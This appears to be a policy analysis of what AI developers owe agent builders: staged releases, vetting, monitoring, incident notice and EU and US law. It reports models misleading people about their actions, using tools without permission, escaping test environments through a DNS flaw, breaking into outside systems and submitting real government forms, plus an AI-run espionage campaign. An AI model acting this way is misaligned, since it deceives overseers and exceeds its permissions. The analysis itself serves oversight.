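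OpenAI both staged and restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and API developers within days. It kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. Ordinary agent builders therefore received a very capable model that should refuse most advanced hacking requests.

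A stage lasting a few days helps a company fix technical faults but gives little protection against rare, harmful actions. When OpenAI replayed its employees' work, serious misbehaviour was so rare that a small group would need to run many thousands of tasks, and someone would have to check them, before anyone could detect a change in the rate.

Later events cast some doubt on OpenAI's safeguards during development. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. The incident did not involve a customer's agent, but it is relevant because securing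 models before release is what the Critical level adds to the High level.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal account. The company had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026), from a Hungarian news site, reports that the model sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more inclined than its predecessor to mislead people about what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its limits and permissions.

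In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because meeting its safety standards would take more time. Builders kept access to GPT-6 Astra but did not receive the new version. OpenAI may still use the same base model for further training. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so holding back GPT-6.1 did not stop OpenAI from developing later versions.

Of the four decisions, this one has the most to do with agents. OpenAI's published thresholds cover a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave, so a framework with only capability thresholds could have allowed its release. The misleading reports were a particularly good reason to withhold it. Builders often rely mainly on a person who reads the agent's account of its work and approves the next step, and that check doesn't protect them if the account is false. OpenAI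 should publish the level it requires so that builders can hold later models to it.

### Who gets onto the list

The value of restricting access depends on how well the developer vets applicants. In October 2024 Anthropic described what it called a non-binding plan to judge potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use was. It could then adjust safeguards for the work of partners that passed. Google lists user verification among the safeguards it may apply but does not describe how it would verify users.

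Those criteria suit a company that wants the model for its own staff. With an agent builder, the developer also needs to know how well the firm protects its access keys and who will use its agent. Even a respectable firm could give criminals access to a restricted function, either unknowingly through poor security or in the ordinary course of selling a popular product.

Whether safeguards still apply inside another firm's product depends on where they operate. Refusals that the developer trained into the model come with it. The developer's filters cover all requests that pass through its own servers, including those from another firm's agent, but a cloud reseller may run different filters. Account checks cover the account holder but not anyone else who uses the model through that account. OpenAI claims to monitor its leading models in "most" external settings, so a builder still has to ask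 whether that includes its own.

Suppose a vetted security firm has access to a restricted hacking function and sells a scanning agent that uses it to 300 clients. If the developer lifts the restriction for every request made with the firm's key, all 300 clients get help that the developer would refuse them directly, and so does anyone who steals a client's login. The developer could forbid the firm to build products on the function, which would be safe but would deny the clients a useful service. It could require each client to verify its identity, but a verified client may still attack somebody. The most precise solution is to lift the restriction only for scans of software that the client has shown it controls. The firm would have to enforce most of this limit because it knows the clients, while the developer could check samples of firms' traffic and refuse access to firms that don't enforce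 it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must already review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, and that review could cover such conditions. Small builders that sign up online never negotiate these contracts, so the default rules have to be right for them.

### Defenders without tools

One objection to restriction is that it leaves honest people unprotected. OpenAI partly accepts this, acknowledging in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that its limits will prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to repair weaknesses in their systems.

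Vetting is harder for some applicants than for others. A bank with a security department can fill in the forms, and the developer probably knows it well already. A volunteer who maintains a free program used by thousands of companies may have no employer to vouch for her, although her program may need the scan more than the bank does. A small builder loses very little by waiting a few extra days for a general release. The main disadvantage is permanent exclusion from the security functions, which becomes more serious if attackers find a way round the filters.

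Restricting a release can give defenders a head start. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and that vetted defenders can repair 50 a week. If the defenders get the model ten weeks before attackers do, the attackers will find 500 flaws instead of 1,000. But this works only if the defenders publish their repairs and other firms install them. If repairs take six months to reach hospitals and small businesses, a ten-week head start does little to protect them.

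Developers can reduce the unfairness without opening the function to everyone. A maintainer needs a list of the flaws in her program more than she needs the model, so the developer or a vetted security firm could run the scan and send her the results. The developer could also publish its criteria for access, answer applications by a deadline and let rejected applicants appeal. If a developer restricts a function and offers small defenders nothing in exchange, the objection is mostly right.

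### When a rival may release it anyway

The other common objection is that restriction achieves nothing if a competitor will soon sell the same ability. All three companies' frameworks allow for this argument, and it is partly sound. If criminals can already use an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, one more model with strong safeguards may add little danger.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose that three developers have equally capable models on open sale, and that each of 100 criminals will carry out one attack if any of the models helps. If one developer withdraws its model, the criminals will use the other two and still carry out 100 attacks. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that its release adds no attacks, although together the three releases make all 100 possible.

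The first developer to release also can't use this argument, because there is no rival model to compare with its own. A prediction that one will appear is much weaker evidence than a model already on sale. Developers have an interest in believing such predictions, so an outsider, such as the government institutes that examined Kimi K3, should make the comparison where possible.

The events of 2026 support the objection only in part. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and by September OpenAI was selling Astra. If the two models are roughly comparable, which nobody has shown, the restriction gave defenders about five months. Yet OpenAI also restricted Astra's strongest functions, which it could have used to win customers from Anthropic, and in October it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Competition evidently did not force either company to sell everything it had, although OpenAI had a commercial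 reason for the October decision, because few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work.

A developer would lose less by holding back a release if its rivals had to follow the same rules. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна reports in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* that OpenAI has proposed requiring all leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies don't end up at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide whose safety arguments are good enough. Both companies would benefit from rules that bound their rivals, but that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

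The availability of rival models is a poor excuse for releasing a model that might cause accidents. A criminal looks for the most useful model available, so releasing another may not increase misuse. But an agent can alter strangers' records by accident while working for its own users, so accidents increase as people give agents more tasks. Suppose that a new model makes one unauthorised change in every 1,000 tasks, and that customers give it a million tasks. If 600,000 of those would otherwise have gone to a rival's agent with the same failure rate, they add no harm. The other 400,000, which nobody would otherwise have given to an agent, produce 400 additional unauthorised changes. A model that works more independently will attract more of these new tasks, so a developer would have good reason to withhold a model like GPT-6.1 Astra even if every competitor were selling something just as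 unreliable.

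## What does a developer owe once other firms' agents are running?

Tests before release can't cover every tool builders will add or every task customers will set, so some hazards appear only in use. A developer should therefore keep watching for problems after release, warn the people who need to know and fix what it can.

### What the developer can see

A developer that hosts its model can look for trouble at several levels. Filters can check each request separately. A monitor can follow a whole conversation, including the results that tools send back, and may catch an agent that started by booking a gym session and has since entered a stranger's account. Staff can also compare weeks of activity on one account, or look for the same pattern across many. These wider checks matter because a single request rarely shows whether the customer had permission for it.

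Serious harm is rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose a developer handles 10 million agent sessions a day, 100 of them harmful (all figures here are invented). A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 10,090 alarms a day, only 90 of them correct. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 105 people working full time. A second, slower monitor that removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct ones would leave 181 alarms, which two people could review. The second monitor would help less if it misjudged the same sessions as the first, which is likely if the developer trained both on similar examples.

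### Customers' secrets

A person who reviews an alarm may see a customer's private text. An agent can send the developer medical notes, unreleased code or the terms of a merger. Builders' trade secrets are also at risk, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents themselves and could learn how a rival's product works from its instructions.

Many customers therefore want the developer to delete their text quickly or never store it. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept API customers' text for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and it let some approved customers opt out of storage. A filter can still check text that isn't stored, but nobody can review it later. If a developer discovers in August that a model misbehaved in June, a 30-day log won't show whose agents did it.

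A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to keep the model version, the time, the names of the tools and the monitor's score for a year, but delete the text after 30 days unless there has been an alarm. If the developer learned of a hazard, it could describe the pattern to builders and ask them to search their own logs, which it would never need to read. This relies on builders to keep logs and search them honestly, so it fails when the builder is the wrongdoer. A developer has good reason to refuse functions such as advanced hacking to accounts for which it stores nothing, but a company whose agent summarises meetings shouldn't have to accept the same inspection.

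LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must preserve. A developer could therefore report an incident on time but have already deleted the text needed to explain it.

When a developer sells its model through a cloud reseller, the reseller does most of the monitoring. The developer may not know which builders use its model, and a criminal it has banned could open an account with the reseller unless the two companies share the names of banned customers. If builders download the weights and run the model themselves, the developer can't see the traffic and learns of trouble from users, researchers or the news.

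### Warning, limiting and stopping agents

Warning builders is the least disruptive response to a fault in the model, and it leaves the decision to people who may know that their agent never uses the faulty function. A limit, such as blocking one kind of tool request, works even if a builder ignores the warning. The developer can also suspend an account, update the model, or withdraw a version from every customer.

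Stopping an agent can cause harm too. An agent moving a patient's appointment may have cancelled the old slot but not yet booked the new one. Unless the agent is doing damage at that moment, the developer should block new tasks first and let current ones finish.

Builders should plan for a sudden loss of access in any case, because a government may order it. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend exports of its latest Mythos and Fable models worldwide and to foreign nationals anywhere, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He was concerned about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Under such an order, a foreign company that makes booking agents could lose access to its model despite doing nothing wrong.

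The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning, offer a repaired version and ask download sites to remove the old one. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require covered developers to be able to shut down their systems. Developers of hosted models could comply, but nobody has a practical way to shut down a model whose weights are on other people's computers.

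### Following up a new hazard

Imagine that a new version of a hosted model sometimes cancels other people's reservations when a website doesn't check who is asking. A good follow-up would go roughly like this, again with invented figures:

1. The developer hears of the problem from its monitor, a builder or an outsider. It reproduces the fault on an imitation website, works out which versions have it and judges how serious it is.
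2. It looks for affected builders. Of 12,000 customers on that version, 900 have given it a tool that changes bookings, and stored sessions from 40 of those contain a suspicious cancellation. Resellers run the same search on their own customers.
3. It warns all 900 that day and recommends an interim precaution, either a person's approval for every cancellation or a return to the previous version. It also sends the 40 the times of the suspicious sessions. If any of the 40 doesn't reply within two days, it blocks that builder's cancellation tool.
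4. It repairs the model, reruns the test and checks that the new version still makes legitimate cancellations. Builders repeat their own tests before they drop the precaution.
5. Someone tells the people who lost their reservations and, where possible, restores them.

The last step is the easiest to neglect. The developer may see only a booking number, while the booking site can match it to a name. If the developer tells the builder, who tells the deployer, who tells the site, and each takes a week, the site hears after three weeks, when the class may be over. The developer should contact the site and the builder at the same time. It can give the site the booking numbers and times without naming its customer, at least at first.

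On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency, the federal standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published advice on parts of this process. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes their ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The practices include severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, and a way to stop an agent quickly. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though deployers can use the advice too.

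The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's rules or safeguards. They exclude actions that result from a prompt injection, which they treat as instructed. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to warn. A gym member who loses a place because of a hidden instruction on a web page has the same need to know as one who loses it because the agent acted without instruction.

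Developers have promised only some of these steps in public. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists commitments to monitor models in training and deployment, and to have an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems. Separately, Anthropic has promised in its technical documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI published a policy in June 2025 for reporting flaws it finds in other companies' software.

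| Step | Public commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the hazard | Monitoring in deployment, under the accord | How much of customers' traffic it covers |
| Identify affected builders | No specific promise in the accord | Who searches a reseller's customers |
| Warn builders | Anthropic's notice before it retires a model | Any deadline for warning of a new hazard |
| Repair the model | An internal team to fix problems, under the accord | How soon, and who confirms the repair |
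| Tell injured third parties | OpenAI's policy on flaws in others' software | People harmed by an agent when the developer has found no such flaw |

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't appear to fill the gap in the third row. A builder that wants a warning within a fixed time will probably have to negotiate for it, which most small builders can't do.

### GTG-1002

Warning the customer doesn't help if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes such a case, a spying campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code, and that it detected in mid-September 2025. The report attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks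 and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic had built the agent as well as the model, but the attackers added their own software and chose the targets.

Anthropic says it spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its account about two months after first detecting the campaign. This order is reasonable for deliberate misuse, because an early public warning could have prompted the attackers to move elsewhere before Anthropic knew who had been affected.

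Security specialists criticised the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Others doubted the 80 to 90% figure, which no outsider could check. Anthropic had first written that the attack made thousands of requests per second, and had to correct this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its work.

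Most of these doubts concern how independently the AI worked. They are a good reason not to rely on the percentage, but a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic found and closed the accounts. The missing traces matter more for a developer's duties. Anthropic could warn the targets it saw in its own traffic, but it couldn't see what the same group did with other tools. Other possible victims needed the traces to check whether they had been attacked. If publishing the traces would have helped the attackers, Anthropic could have explained that and said who had received them privately.

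### The Medicare portal and the timing of notice

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. On 6 October it admitted that its response had not been good enough. The agent was OpenAI's own, so the case is relevant to how quickly a developer should give notice, but not to how a deployer should behave.

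OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the access, depending on which day in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Faster reporting alone would have removed less than half of the delay.

Anthropic had a similar problem. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department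 on 8 October. Anthropic was probably quicker than OpenAI to report the incidents it found, but it took more than four months to notice the first application.

Both companies missed actions by agents they ran themselves, where they had no customer's privacy to protect. They will often see less of an agent that another firm runs. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

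A developer should tell the owner of an affected system within a day or two of finding credible evidence, even if it is still investigating. The first message need only include the system, the time and what the agent seems to have done. Some early notices will be wrong, and each will take somebody an afternoon to check, but waiting is usually worse because the owner may routinely delete the logs that hold the evidence. Prompt notice also matters when there was no break-in. Curi and colleagues report that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and detectives may spend time on such a tip until the police learn where it came from.

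### The White House statement on immediate disclosure

The visa applications led the White House to make demands of every AI company through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up on 4 October 2026. In a statement that Curi and colleagues printed in full on 9 October, the force said companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat. Its leaders also expected Anthropic to be open with the public and to help anyone harmed. They called notification and remediation "not optional" and a critical national security obligation.

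The statement has no clear legal force. Its authors cite no statute, regulation or executive order, and they name no penalty. They refer to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, which appears to be the voluntary accord of September. Officials' later behaviour also suggests that no binding rule existed:

- On 15 October the force adopted its charter. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, repeats.
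- On 17 October its chair, Jay Clayton, pointed to the visa case as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) recounts.
- On 12 November CNA reported that Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of the reporting system, was still working on national standards.

Axios's headline used the word "mandate", but "demand" would have been more accurate. A company would still be unwise to ignore the statement. One of the force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies under existing law. The Justice Department has also set up a group to coordinate its civil and criminal cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

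The demand, read literally, covers agents that other firms build, since incidents with those agents also involve the developer's model. The leaders don't say whether a developer must report incidents it cannot see, or whether "immediately" means after the incident, after its discovery or after an investigation. Clayton said on 17 October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. That is simple to apply to Anthropic's own test agent, but when a booking company runs an agent on Anthropic's model, both companies have a product involved.

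By November the administration was trying to encourage reports as well as demand them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes the relief as leniency for companies whose defences had been overwhelmed by AI attackers. If Geller is right, the relief would do little to make a developer report incidents involving its own model.

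The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days from the adoption of its charter, to make its recommendations. In the meantime, a developer has to look to statutes, not this statement, for its legal deadline for reporting an incident.

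## Which of these duties are written into law?

Some statutes set deadlines for reporting incidents, but they cover few developers and mostly concern very serious harm. The EU's AI Act has the widest range of duties, covering testing, precautions and reports to regulators. It also requires developers to give information directly to the firms that build on their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, deal mainly with what the largest developers publish and what they report to the state. Neither requires them to tell agent builders anything. At federal level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments and on older laws that apply to AI companies as they do to other businesses.

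### Who counts as a developer in the EU

The AI Act calls a developer a "provider". It defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke). The Act covers providers that place a model on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it and wherever they have their offices. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have duties under the Act although they are based in California.

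A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that description is vague, the European Commission also treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

A builder that sells an agent under its own name is usually a provider too, but of an AI system rather than a model, and has separate duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a builder that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

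Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because the Act treats those models as carrying systemic risk. Article 51 sets out the test, and Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the July 2026 text. A model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

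A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross it. Doubling the text doesn't suddenly make a model dangerous, so compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. But a developer can calculate it before training begins, and can't lower it by testing the model badly. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

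### What agent builders are entitled to know

Article 53(1)(b), in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers of general-purpose models to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to meet their own obligations, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. Openly licensed models are exempt, except those with systemic risk.

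Those items are mostly technical. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, the developer must describe:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable use policies
- the release date, the methods of distribution and the licence
- how the model can interact with outside hardware or software, and the relevant software versions
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
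- the instructions, infrastructure and tools that a builder needs to integrate the model
- the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable

The list doesn't include dangerous capabilities, test results, unauthorised actions, safeguards or recommended permissions. OpenAI could supply every item for GPT-6 Astra without mentioning how often the model tried to get round barriers in tests. The item on outside software is the most relevant to agents, but a developer could satisfy it by explaining the format of a tool request.

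A builder that wants more has to rely on the general requirement. Annex XII is only a minimum, and a tendency to make unauthorised purchases is a limitation in the ordinary sense. A developer might reply that "limitations" means tasks the model does badly, or that its test results are trade secrets, which Article 53 protects. The builder has the better argument, because nobody understands an agent's model well without knowing that it sometimes exceeds its instructions. But the Commission had not decided any case on this point by December 2026.

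Regulators are entitled to more information than builders are. The developer must keep technical documentation that covers the testing process and results, and must give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises model developers. A company that only deploys an agent has no right of its own to information under Article 53(1)(b), so it depends on what the builder passes on.

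The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply, makes this duty more practical. The European Commission provides a standard form with the Code's transparency chapter. Signatories also agree to answer a builder's request for further information needed for the same purposes, normally within 14 days. A booking company could ask whether the model altered other people's records in tests. If it gets no proper answer, it can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for such firms.

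### What Article 55 adds for the most capable models

A developer whose model carries systemic risk has four further duties under Article 55:

1. It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests.
2. It must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
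3. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, it must also report to national authorities.
4. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty explicitly covers use of the model, so a developer can't leave other firms' agents out of its assessment just because it doesn't run them. But it only has to consider risks large enough to count as systemic. An agent that could bring down hospitals' computer systems would pose such a risk, but one that sometimes cancels a stranger's reservation probably wouldn't.

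Article 55 contains no fixed list of tests or precautions. The details are in the Code's safety and security chapter, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as mainly covering these four duties. Under the Act, developers "may rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised European standards give a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume the developer complies. CSET describes signing the Code as giving this presumption too, which the Act does not support. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

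### Scaffolds and agents in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the Act to requiring developers to test their models in setups like the agents other firms will build. It asks signatories to use elicitation that at least matches what a realistic wrongdoer could achieve, and scaffolds and tools equivalent to those in the model's expected use. That use includes products the developer is planning, as well as products already built on similar models if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of the new model.

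A signatory that knows its customers run models in OpenClaw therefore shouldn't test for severe hacking risks in a plain chat window. The rule doesn't cover scaffolds the developer doesn't know about. For those, the Code says developers should include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for abilities the tests missed and for later improvements. Signatories choose the margin themselves, so its value depends on whether the AI Office challenges small ones.

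Signatories to the Code also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own staff are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has nevertheless called outside testing an obligation of the Act itself.

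The Code's rules on releasing a model go further than any of the American laws. A signatory should proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and should otherwise withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. The suggested precautions include giving vetted users access first and providing tools that help several companies' agents work together safely, such as model identifiers and incident-monitoring systems. The developer judges the risks itself, but has to explain its judgment in a document that it sends to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. Builders have no right to see this document, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls one of the chapter's most notable commitments.

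The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days for a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Article 55 of the Act requires only that developers report without undue delay, although the law firm BCLP attributes the two-day and five-day limits to the Act.

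The deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so they have little effect if nobody is monitoring for incidents. If the Medicare portal had been European and the breach serious enough, OpenAI would have missed the five-day deadline, but its longer delay in discovering the breach would not have broken any deadline. The Code partly addresses this by calling for signatories to tell builders and users how to report incidents to them. It doesn't require the developer to warn builders about incidents or to contact the owner of the affected system.

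### High-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. These rules are the most promising part of the Act for builders who need help from a developer, but they don't apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

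Article 25 of the EU AI Act divides duties among the firms in the AI supply chain. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, made it much more specific. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires a written agreement between the firm responsible for a high-risk system and any supplier of an AI model used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except for suppliers of general-purpose models.

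A recruitment company that builds an agent on Claude to reject weak applications would have to prove that its system meets the rules on accuracy and human oversight, among others, and could insist that Anthropic provide what it needs to do so. A large developer might still offer every customer the same short contract. The AI Office may draw up voluntary model terms, which would help small builders more than a right to negotiate with a company hundreds of times their size.

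Another part of Article 25 applies when a firm changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", hand over enough technical documentation and give targeted access for testing. Agent builders need almost exactly this help, but the duty belongs to the provider of a system. It would cover OpenAI if a firm turned one of OpenAI's finished agents into a recruitment tool. A builder that uses only a model through an API has to get the same information and access through the written agreement.

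The original provider can also avoid the duty to cooperate and hand over documents by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough. That is reasonable for a company that doesn't want its product used this way, but it would be a poor result if a developer included the sentence and knowingly kept selling to recruitment companies.

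### What the Commission can do

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model for its own tests, require measures to reduce a risk, and make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says it prefers to hold technical talks with developers before using these powers.

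*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission must take into account commitments made in a code of practice when it sets the amount.

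The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that, for the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices, the AI Office supervises AI systems offered by the same company as the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others. If Anthropic sells a finished agent, the AI Office can therefore examine both the agent and the model. If a French company builds the agent on Claude, a French authority supervises the agent while the AI Office supervises the model, and each may need information that the other holds.

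The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The summer's incidents soon led the AI Office to make more specific requests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office took advice from its scientific panel and asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and usage monitoring.

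On 6 November the office sent the two companies further questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A reporting duty can't solve that last problem unless companies must also monitor their agents.

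In December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced any infringement or fine under these rules.

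### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies may have a good defence, because the incidents happened during testing. Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market. This exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an agent that escapes by accident isn't obviously part of one.

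Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists think the Act doesn't apply to these incidents, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also describes lawyers disputing its scope. A Commission official thinks the rules don't apply during the test phase but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

Each side has some support in the text. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. But the exclusion is broad, and under the official's reading, whether the Act applies depends on whether the test fails. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as evidence that the companies assessed risks badly during internal research.

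The dispute hardly affects agents that other firms build, because the exclusion stops protecting the developer once a model is on the market, and builders normally can't use a model before then. A builder with early access to an unreleased model could be an exception.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

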